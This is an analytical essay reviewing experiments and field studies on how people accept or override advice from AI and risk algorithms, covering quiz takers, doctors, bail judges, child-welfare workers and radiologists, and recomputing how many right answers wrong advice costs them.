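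In the first experiment, participants declined 36 percent of the questions when they worked alone and 6 percent when they could ask the AI. In a repeat, the share fell from 44 to 3 percent. These participants chose whether to ask for advice, so the results might reflect the kinds of questions people seek help with. The last experiment removed that choice by displaying the AI's answer automatically. It also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table shows the results per 100 questions, with the number of wrong answers calculated by subtracting the two published figures from 100.

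| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| AI answer shown, no payment | 7 | 1 | 92 |
| No AI, payment | 27 | 39 | 34 |
| AI answer shown, payment | 14 | 7 | 79 |

Without payment, the AI's answers added 54 wrong answers per 100 questions. About 20 of these replaced a right answer and about 34 replaced an "I don't know", so most were neither wrong switches nor wrong refusals. If an advice-first study doesn't let people decline to answer, or doesn't count how often they do, all of the added errors will look like people abandoning their own judgment.

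The loss of right answers was still large, at 20 out of 27 without payment and 13 out of 27 with it. But people probably held these answers weakly. In another of the experiments, participants without AI or payment rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average. People in the answer-first studies also mostly gave up answers they weren't sure of.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this behaviour can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50 percent likely to be right. Paid participants with access to AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so answering made sense by their own estimate. Their mistake was to believe the AI, and the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Newer models that the researchers tried,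 including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

### Used-car prices without a first answer

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed 240 people used-car listings together with an AI's verdict on whether the price was reasonable or too high. Each participant made one decision about each of 16 cars. The researchers didn't record participants' answers before showing the advice, and they had no group that judged the cars without AI.

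Participants overrode right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. More than two thirds of the overrides were therefore mistakes, mainly because the researchers had selected cars on which the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected 28 percent of the right advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. If they had overridden the AI in the same number of trials chosen at random, they would have rejected right advice in 22.9 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 7.6 percent, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to disagree. Their final accuracy was about 64 percent, 11 points below the AI's.

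The experiment thus shows that people accepted wrong advice 61 percent of the time, but not how often it made them switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The advice did almost no harm if people working alone would have misjudged 60 percent of those cars, but it doubled their errors if they would have misjudged 30 percent.

Some participants saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical details, as well as the AI's overall verdict. When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference.

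Written explanations also led people to follow correct advice more often, but did not clearly change how often they rejected wrong advice. Participants who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations were 5 points more accurate than those who saw neither. They were hardly better at telling the AI's correct advice from its wrong advice, so Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain to more frequent agreement with an AI that was usually right.

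### The missing baseline

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors saw in 140 of the consultations. The other 120 served as the comparison group, in which the researchers recorded the suggestions but didn't show them to the doctors.

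When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first-choice diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 percent) where the doctor could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40.4 percent) where the doctor could not. A study without the second group would have reported 57 percent over-reliance, but only about 17 percentage points of that could be due to the advice. With so few cases, this difference is not statistically significant.

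The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how many diagnoses doctors missed because of the AI's wrong suggestions. Doctors named the right diagnosis first in 79 of the 140 assisted consultations. The AI was also right in 73 of these, which leaves 6 in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. The same subtraction for the unassisted consultations leaves 14 such cases.

| Doctor's first-choice diagnosis when the AI was wrong | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
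|---|---|---|
| Right | 14 (30%) | 6 (12%) |
| Same mistake as the AI | 19 (40%) | 29 (57%) |
| A different mistake | 14 (30%) | 16 (31%) |

If these figures are right, almost all the extra matches replaced right diagnoses, and about 60 percent of the right diagnoses were lost. So the 57 percent acceptance rate greatly overstates how often the AI changed the diagnosis, while the 17-point difference makes the loss among doctors who would have been right look small. With counts of 6 and 14, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 percent to more than 80 percent. The comparison is also imperfect because the doctors who saw the suggestions may have asked different questions and so given the AI different information.

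### How many right answers does wrong advice cost?

The share of right answers that people lose can be calculated for any experiment that has an unaided group and reports accuracy when the advice is wrong. This share is the closest equivalent to the rate of wrong switches in an answer-first study. Where possible, the table also shows the share of wrong answers that people corrected when the advice was right. All these shares are net differences between groups.

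| Experiment | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected by right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment, all puzzles | 46% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no payment, all experiments | 27.5% | 9.2% | 67% | – |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, last experiment, with payment | 27% | 14% | 48% | – |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 30% | 12% | 60% | 49% |

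All four losses are above the answer-first maximum of 29 percent, so fair counting shrinks the gap but doesn't eliminate it. When the advice was right, people in the advice-first experiments also corrected nearly half of their wrong answers, compared with about a third in the answer-first data that Berger and colleagues pooled. They seem to have been more willing to take both good and bad advice, and no better at telling them apart.

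The remaining gap cannot all be attributed to the order. Most of the answer-first studies asked clinicians to read images in their own field, while the puzzles and film questions were hard for most participants and a chatbot supplied an answer in fluent prose. Experiments that vary only the order have found much smaller effects, but only one of those described here used a chatbot, and that chatbot's advice was mostly good. It is uncertain whether answering first would have protected people from a chatbot's confident but wrong advice.

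### Planted errors in medical studies

The most striking results for clinicians come from experiments in which researchers planted errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

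These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so they don't isolate the harm that wrong advice does, though they are often read that way. Part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers could be the benefit of right advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was 71 percent with right advice and 31 percent with wrong advice, but only 15 points of that 40-point gap were harm from wrong advice, and the rest was the benefit of right advice. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large the effect is.

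*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, has the same limitation. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

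The group with the planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group without them. Its physicians named the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. These averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the other three cases, the physicians in this group were right in about 62 percent of those. They resisted wrong advice far better than the puzzle solvers did, though many of them may never have looked at it. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much the errors lowered scores compared with having no advice.

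### What high error rates do to the estimates

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough cases of wrong advice to study, and this inflates the overall harm from the advice. Shaw and Nave's chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Even with half its answers wrong, access to it raised average accuracy from 46 to about 51 percent. If it had been wrong one time in ten and people had treated it the same way, they would have reached 67 percent. They would have done worse with it than without it only if it had been wrong more than 62 percent of the time.

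Planted errors can also appear in cases that a real AI would get right, which tend to be easier for people too. The primary care simulation used the AI's own mistakes, which were mostly on hard cases. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestions were right in 30 percent of the consultations where the AI was wrong and 64 percent of those where it was right. If wrong advice makes 60 percent of right answers wrong, it lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points in the cases the AI got wrong, but planted errors would lower it by about 39 points in the cases the AI got right.

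On the other hand, people who notice many errors may become more suspicious than they would be of a good AI. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right. They accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5 percent of the right ones. (The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be slightly higher.)

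Average trust fell only a little over the session. Participants accepted about two thirds of the recommendations, although they would have been right more often by rejecting them all than by accepting them all. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that feedback can have a larger effect, although participants there received it together with a bonus.

In everyday use, people have less reason to be suspicious of an AI that makes few mistakes, and they often don't learn right away whether it was right. They may therefore accept a larger share of its wrong advice than the experiments suggest, but make fewer mistakes overall from following it. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted a wrong recommendation in 26 of every 100 decisions. If an AI were wrong 5 percent of the time and people accepted 90 percent of its mistakes, they would accept wrong advice in 4.5 of every 100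 decisions.

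## Overrides in courts and public agencies, judged by later outcomes

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, could check predictions of rearrest against police records. Court records of pretrial release decisions are less complete. They show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or committed a new crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released.

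### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge and an algorithm assess the same 100 defendants, and each would release 80. In the invented table below, misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

| | Defendants | Would commit misconduct if released | Does anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm would both release | 70 | 7 | yes |
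| Only the judge would release | 10 | 2 | yes |
| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | 5 | no |
| Both would detain | 10 | 5 | no |

Of the 80 people the judge releases, 9 commit misconduct, or 11 percent. Of the 80 people the algorithm would have released, 12 would have committed misconduct, or 15 percent, so the judge chose better. But a researcher has outcomes for only 70 of the algorithm's 80 choices, because the judge detained the other 10. Those 10 were more likely to commit misconduct, and without them the algorithm's rate falls to 10 percent. A simple comparison therefore makes the algorithm look better than the judge.

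From the records alone, the algorithm's true rate could be from 9 to 21 percent, depending on what the ten unseen people would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, had the same problem with real bail decisions. Under the best and worst assumptions about how every detained defendant would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

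### How differences between judges fill the gap

The published article has the same main result as the 2023 working paper, which gives the detailed figures. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, then converts the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention only for defendants with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, who account for 16 percent of cases.

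Judges saw the recommendation in a report that also contained facts the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They usually made their decision before the hearing, based on this report. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release, 54 percent of those to detain, and 18 percent overall.

Nobody recorded what the judges would have decided without the advice, so we can't count wrong switches or wrong refusals. Classifying each override as right or wrong doesn't work well either. The published figures imply that about 29 percent of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation later committed misconduct. By the experiments' standard, the judges were right about the other 71 percent. But 29 percent is about twice the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released in line with the recommendation, so the judges might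 have done better by releasing other people.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores:

Effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates count only released defendants. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order will score zero, so any other score reflects which defendants the judge released rather than how many.

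The algorithm's rate depends on what detained defendants would have done, which the differences between judges help estimate. Within a shift, cases went to judges almost at random, so each judge received a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone with a risk score below some cutoff, that judge's record would show the misconduct rate for that whole group, including the kinds of people stricter judges detained.

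Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, draw a straight line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line reaches a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those the algorithm recommended releasing. The researchers repeat this for other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

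### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than choosing at random whom to release.

The 90 percent figure has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true share is probably at least 78 percent. The 69 percent figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 percent. The algorithm was also only slightly better than chance. At a release rate of about 84 percent, its misconduct rate was 13.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for random choice, so a judge who did slightly worse than the algorithm could also do worse than chance.

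These results depend on fitting a straight line. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent, higher than the 14.7 percent estimated for all defendants. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these rates imply that the people they detained would have committed misconduct only about 9 percent of the time if released. That figure is very uncertain, and it would be surprising if judges had detained safer people than they released. Fitting a curve instead lowers the estimate for all defendants to 13.5 percent, which implies an implausible 2 percent for those detained.

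The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues also point out that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. That rate covers only released defendants. By their estimates, total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, with 17 more of those defendants released.

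### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well in one half of the period tended to do well in the other. The correlation was 0.64 after correcting for statistical noise, so the differences aren't just luck. But the data are too noisy to identify which individual judges are good, and 10 percent of the 62 judges is only about six people.

Angelova and colleagues call a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that the judge does worse than the algorithm is below 90 percent, so even a judge who is 85 percent likely to do worse counts as high-skill. As a group, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. The gap is probably exaggerated, because they used the same data to sort the judges and to measure the difference.

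High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records, but facts that the algorithm ignores seem to have helped the high-skill judges and misled the others. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs, and both imitations did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

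For example, low-skill judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They also became stricter after handling the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 judges, the high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

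These explanations are plausible, but a sample of 62 judges gives them limited support. The difference between the two groups' reactions to violent cases is slightly less than two standard errors. Angelova and colleagues also tested eight characteristics, including experience, political affiliation and how often a judge overrode the algorithm. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers 25 points less likely to be high-skill. Even if none of the eight mattered, at least one would appear statistically significant about a third of the time.

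High-skill judges also imposed drug and alcohol conditions 9 points more often and pretrial supervision 13 points more often. If these measures prevent misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it.

### Overrides that may carry real information

Officials are more likely to catch an algorithm's mistakes when they can check the facts behind its score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed the workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A software fault corrupted some of the tool's inputs, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced, as if experimenters had planted errors.

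The workers made up for many of these errors. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except near the top of the scale. The tool flagged the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Workers overrode 34 percent of all flags and 43 percent of those that appeared by mistake.

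Workers therefore went along with 57 percent of the mistaken flags. As in the advice-first experiments, this figure overstates how often the advice changed a decision, because workers investigated about 45 percent of all reports both before and after they began using the tool.

Later outcomes also favour the workers. Among investigated reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. But this evidence has the same gap as the bail data, because outcomes exist only for reports the workers chose to investigate.

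These overrides are weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem. Catching a malfunction is easier than improving on a tool that works properly, and the workers could look up the correct data, which was still in the county's records. Workers who ignored the score and just read the records would also have appeared to catch its errors. They didn't ignore it completely, since they investigated 71 percent of the reports that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58 percent before the tool arrived. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the model was meant to produce, regardless of what later happened to the child.

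College advisors may know things that administrative records don't contain. One advisor learned that a student's medical condition made it hard to walk long distances, and helped plan a schedule with classrooms close together. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for signs of such knowledge at Georgia State University, where advisors could use a tool that predicted which students were at risk. The advisors logged 20 kinds of action, such as correcting a schedule or recommending career counselling.

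The researchers paired students with nearly identical records and randomly swapped the advisors' actions within pairs. If the actions neither drew on outside information nor affected the students' results, the real actions should predict those results no better than the swapped ones. The real actions predicted results better for five of the 20 kinds of action. These five made up two thirds of all the advisors' actions, and Schechtman and colleagues describe them as "potentially expertly targeted".

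The researchers say "potentially" because they prove that data of this kind cannot establish expertise. For example, recommending a schedule predicted that a student would enrol again, but the students who ask for a schedule may be those who already plan to return. Three of the five kinds of action predicted worse results, either because advisors had noticed students in trouble or because the actions did harm. The advisors' notes, which often mention money problems and personal circumstances, support the first explanation. The two-thirds figure also counts every action of a kind that passed the test, whether or not that particular action drew on special knowledge.

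The researchers didn't have the tool's predictions for these students, so they couldn't tell when an advisor overrode one. The study is good evidence that advisors have useful information the tool lacks. The bail judges also had information of this kind, but most of them apparently used it badly.

### How a recommendation can shift the blame

Officials can also follow a recommendation because it protects them, whether or not they believe it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, people can blame the judge, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well.

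*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate this motive from the information in the advice. Pretrial officers there already rated each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, and could tell the judge the rating by telephone. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Judges who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about any defendant, so the recommendation should not have changed their decisions if it worked only by giving them information.

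Decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 percent, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase could be due to information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, or about 5 to 6 points, among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, although any judge could already see that they were low risk.

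Albright's explanation is that judges could now share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. The study doesn't measure blame directly, however, and judges may instead have deferred to the legislature or taken the easier path, since overriding the recommendation required a reason, though a few words on the telephone were enough. The abstract on Albright's research page refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the same general idea by treating a recommendation as a default and assuming that overruling it has a downside for the decision-maker.

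A judge who follows correct advice more often to avoid blame hasn't become better at recognising it. In Kentucky, the share of lenient decisions rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every risk score that carried a recommendation of leniency, but Albright doesn't measure whether the additional releases led to misconduct. Participants in laboratory experiments usually face no public blame, so their error rates may not apply to officials who do.

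Even with this protection, Kentucky's judges required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's findings, because some defendants can pay bail and go home, so less use of money bail may not greatly reduce the number of people in jail.

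### When officials pursue other aims

An algorithm predicts one outcome, but an official may have good reasons to care about others. The child welfare tool estimates long-term risk, while hotline workers must also consider what the caller said, whether the agency has recently investigated the family and how many investigations it can carry out. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating compliance as a measure of trust, because a worker can believe a high score and still have a sound reason not to investigate.

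The same objection applies to the bail study. A judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant who has a job or children to care for, and this would look like poor prediction in the comparison with the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues reply first that the law allows judges in this city to consider only the risk of misconduct. If judges pursue other aims anyway, they are doing worse at the task the law gives them, although the researchers concede that the cause may not be poor prediction.

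The researchers also tested three other possible explanations for why judges did worse than the algorithm. The first is that judges care mainly about serious crimes and tolerate missed hearings. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, and results were similar when they counted only violent crimes. The second is that judges give up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third did produce smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones. The third is that judges favour certain kinds of defendants. When the researchers divided cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in every group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

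These checks make it unlikely that other aims explain the whole result, but they can't rule out aims that vary within the groups, such as sparing parents of young children. This defence also applies only to bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk tools in criminal courts and find little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. They note that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, which no risk score measures. The law allows judges to pursue several such aims at sentencing, so a higher reoffending rate after overrides wouldn't by itself show that the judges had made mistakes.

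## Disagreements in hospitals, settled by expert review or later diagnosis

A hospital can usually find out more about a disputed X-ray, whereas a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The hospital keeps the image, so another expert can review it, and a cancer that the radiologist missed will often be diagnosed later. These two checks can give different results, even for the same X-rays.

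### Many false alarms, but more of the disputed cancers

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts. A commercial AI tool analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The trial mainly tested whether moving the AI's suspicious cases to the front of the queue would speed up cancer diagnosis. It did not, and the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without. The radiologists and radiographers who wrote the reports had the AI's output for every X-ray, so the trial also shows how often they disagreed with it.

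The AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30 percent). Experienced colleagues at the same hospitals then reviewed most of these. According to them, the AI marked 28,133 findings that were not there and missed 5,777 that were. They confirmed only a third of the findings the AI had marked on these X-rays. The largest group of false alarms (11,284) concerned opacities, which are pale patches on the lung.

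These are counts of findings, and one X-ray can have several, so they don't give the number of disagreements in which the AI was right. A report can agree with the AI about an enlarged heart and disagree about a nodule, so some of the AI's confirmed findings were probably in the report too. Woznitza and colleagues write that the AI was right and the reporter wrong in a small number of disagreements, but they have not yet fully counted these cases.

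The later diagnoses are more favourable to the AI. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients, and the table shows how the AI and the report had classified their X-rays.

| Who called the X-ray abnormal | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 38 |
| Only the report | 22 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 53 | 106 |
| Neither | 33 | 177 |

When the AI and the human reader disagreed about whether an X-ray was abnormal, the AI had called it abnormal in 53 of 75 cases (71 percent). "Abnormal" covers any finding, so in some of these cases the AI may have marked something other than the tumour.

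The AI can be wrong in most disagreements and still catch more of the disputed cancers than the reporters, because only 0.6 percent of the X-rays led to a lung cancer diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues don't report how many X-rays only one side called abnormal, but suppose the AI alone flagged 12,000 and the reporters alone flagged 4,000. Judged only on lung cancer, the AI would be right about the 53 patients with cancer among its 12,000 and the 3,978 without it among the reporters' 4,000, or 25 percent of the 16,000 disagreements. The Singapore mammography study showed the same pattern.

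Raising more alarms, which takes no skill, could explain some of the AI's lead on the cancers, but probably not all of it. Of the 86 cancers on X-rays that reporters had called normal, the AI flagged 53, or 62 percent. To match that by chance, it would have had to flag 62 percent of all X-rays with normal reports. It almost certainly flagged far fewer, since it disagreed with the report on only 30 percent of all X-rays.

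Nobody recorded what the reporters would have written without the AI, so we can't calculate the rate of either error. The 53 cancers are the trial's closest equivalent to wrong refusals. Wrong switches would be even harder to find, because the reporter and the AI end up agreeing. If a radiologist noticed a shadow but dismissed it because the AI had called the X-ray normal, the case would be among the 33 that both called normal.

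### How many disputed X-rays needed action

The trial's abstract reports that expert review identified actionable findings in 6,750 of the disputed X-rays, or 23.9 percent, but the detailed results give a lower number. Reviewers examined 26,505 of the 28,261 X-rays and skipped the other 1,756 because the researchers had capped reviews for common and less serious findings.

| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays | Later lung cancers |
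|---|---|---|
| No action | 21,511 | 57 |
| Suspected lung cancer, refer for CT scan | 672 | 232 |
| Lung nodule, needs CT scan | 559 | 52 |
| Action in primary care | 3,077 | 21 |
| Other hospital care | 686 | 16 |

The last four rows add up to 4,994 actionable cases, or 18.8 percent of the X-rays that reviewers examined. The headline figure of 6,750 is higher by 1,756, the number of X-rays that nobody reviewed. It apparently comes from subtracting the "no action" cases from all 28,261 disagreements, which counts every unreviewed X-ray as actionable. The researchers had skipped those X-rays because the disagreement was unlikely to be serious.

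Even the lower figure is not a count of reporters' mistakes, because a suspicious mass needs action even if the original report described it and the disagreement was about something else. Lung cancer was later diagnosed in 387 patients with disputed X-rays, and for about 312 of them, both the AI and the report had called the X-ray abnormal.

Reviewers had recommended no action in 57 (15 percent) of the 378 cancer cases they examined. Some of these tumours may not have been visible yet, so we can't say how many the reviewers overlooked. But a reviewer siding with a normal report did not prove that the patient was well.

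Lung cancer was later diagnosed after about 1.4 percent of the disputed X-rays, compared with 0.3 percent of the others. One reason may be that an X-ray with several abnormalities gives the AI and the reporter more to disagree about.

### A near-even split on fractures

The AI did better on broken bones, where the answer is usually visible on the image. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared a fracture-detection tool with radiologists' reports at Semmelweis University in Budapest. In November 2023 the radiologists worked without the tool, and the researchers ran it on the same images afterwards. In February 2024 the radiologists could consult it. A musculoskeletal radiologist with nine years' experience decided which fractures were real.

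In February, the AI was right in 1,075 of 1,143 cases and the radiologists in 1,067, and they disagreed in 144. Each case either has a fracture or doesn't, so exactly one side is right in every disagreement. Since the AI was right in 8 more cases overall, it was right in (144 + 8) / 2 = 76 of the disagreements and the radiologists in the other 68. For November, the same calculation gives 81 for the AI and 101 for the radiologists. Gurabi and colleagues also report how many fractures only one side detected, which allows a finer breakdown of the disagreements.

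| | November, without AI | February, AI optional |
|---|---|---|
| AI right about a fracture the radiologist missed | 63 | 57 |
| AI right that there was no fracture | 18 | 19 |
| Radiologist right about a fracture the AI missed | 71 | 37 |
| Radiologist right that there was no fracture | 30 | 31 |
| AI's share of disagreements | 45% | 53% |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 |

Both splits are close enough to even that chance could explain the difference. They also depend on the counting method. Gurabi and colleagues counted each fracture as a separate case, so if the AI drew one box around two neighbouring fractures, it could be marked wrong on the second. They also treated the AI's "doubtful" results as fractures, which gave it fewer misses and more false alarms. When cases are counted by patient, the AI and the radiologists were both 96.5 percent accurate in February, so each was right in half of their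 disagreements.

The largest change between the two months was in the fractures that only the radiologists found, which fell from 71 to 37. Gurabi and colleagues suggest that the AI became more effective in routine use. But letting radiologists see its output can't have changed that output, so it is more likely that the February fractures were easier for the AI. The drop therefore doesn't show that access to the AI made the radiologists worse.

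The February figures also don't measure how often radiologists wrongly rejected the AI's advice. Nobody recorded when radiologists consulted the AI, so they may have rejected its advice on some of the 57 fractures they missed and never looked at it on others.

The zero in the last row is suspicious. The AI made 68 mistakes in February and the radiologists made 76. If these mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong in four or five of the same cases, and in more if some fractures are hard for everyone or if radiologists copied the AI's mistakes. The reference radiologist probably didn't catch the shared mistakes. Gurabi and colleagues write that an expert reviewed the discrepancies to refine the correct answers, but there is no discrepancy to review when both sides make the same mistake.

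### One adjudicator and 546 disputes

The radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital were right in all but two of the 546 disagreements in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*. This result depends partly on a strict definition of agreement. The AI and the radiologist's report had to match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules, and did so on only 104 of 650 scans. On 206 of the other 546, they differed only in details that would not affect the patient's care.

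The other 340 disagreements supposedly involved nodules that could affect care, which generally means solid nodules of at least 6 millimetres. But the published examples in this group include a 4-millimetre nodule and a 2-millimetre nodule. The researchers either applied the definition inconsistently or mislabelled the examples, so the number of serious disagreements may be too high.

A chest radiologist with 21 years of experience settled each dispute after looking at both the AI's output and the original report. An adjudicator who sees a reasonable-looking measurement of 5 millimetres in a colleague's report can easily accept it, even if they might have measured the nodule at 6 or 7 without seeing the report. They may then judge whether the report was defensible, which is an easier test to pass than whether it was closer to the truth than the AI.

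Independent experts rarely agree as often as this adjudicator agreed with the reports. HealthExec, in *High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*, describes a study in which reviewers judged doctors' responses to 487 drug alerts and agreed on 78 percent. If two reviewers are equally good and make independent mistakes, that level of agreement means each is right about 87 percent of the time. An adjudicator with that accuracy would have sided with the AI in about 70 of the 546 disputes, even if the reports had all been correct. A specialist may well be more reliable on scans than these reviewers were on drug alerts, but two reversals are still very few for an independent second opinion.

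The AI may have been wrong in most of these disputes. Of the 340 serious ones, 180 were about whether there was a nodule, which an experienced radiologist can often settle by looking at the scan. But the ratio of 544 to 2 does not reliably measure how often the radiologists were right. The hospital could measure that by asking several radiologists to read the disputed scans without seeing either original answer, or by comparing the original answers with follow-up scans.

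### When prescribers override drug alerts

Hospitals have far more experience with disagreements between doctors and prescribing software, which may warn of an allergy or a drug interaction when a doctor orders a drug. Most of these systems follow fixed rules, unlike the AI tools above. But the doctor chooses the drug before seeing the warning, as in an answer-first experiment, so overriding a correct warning is a wrong refusal.

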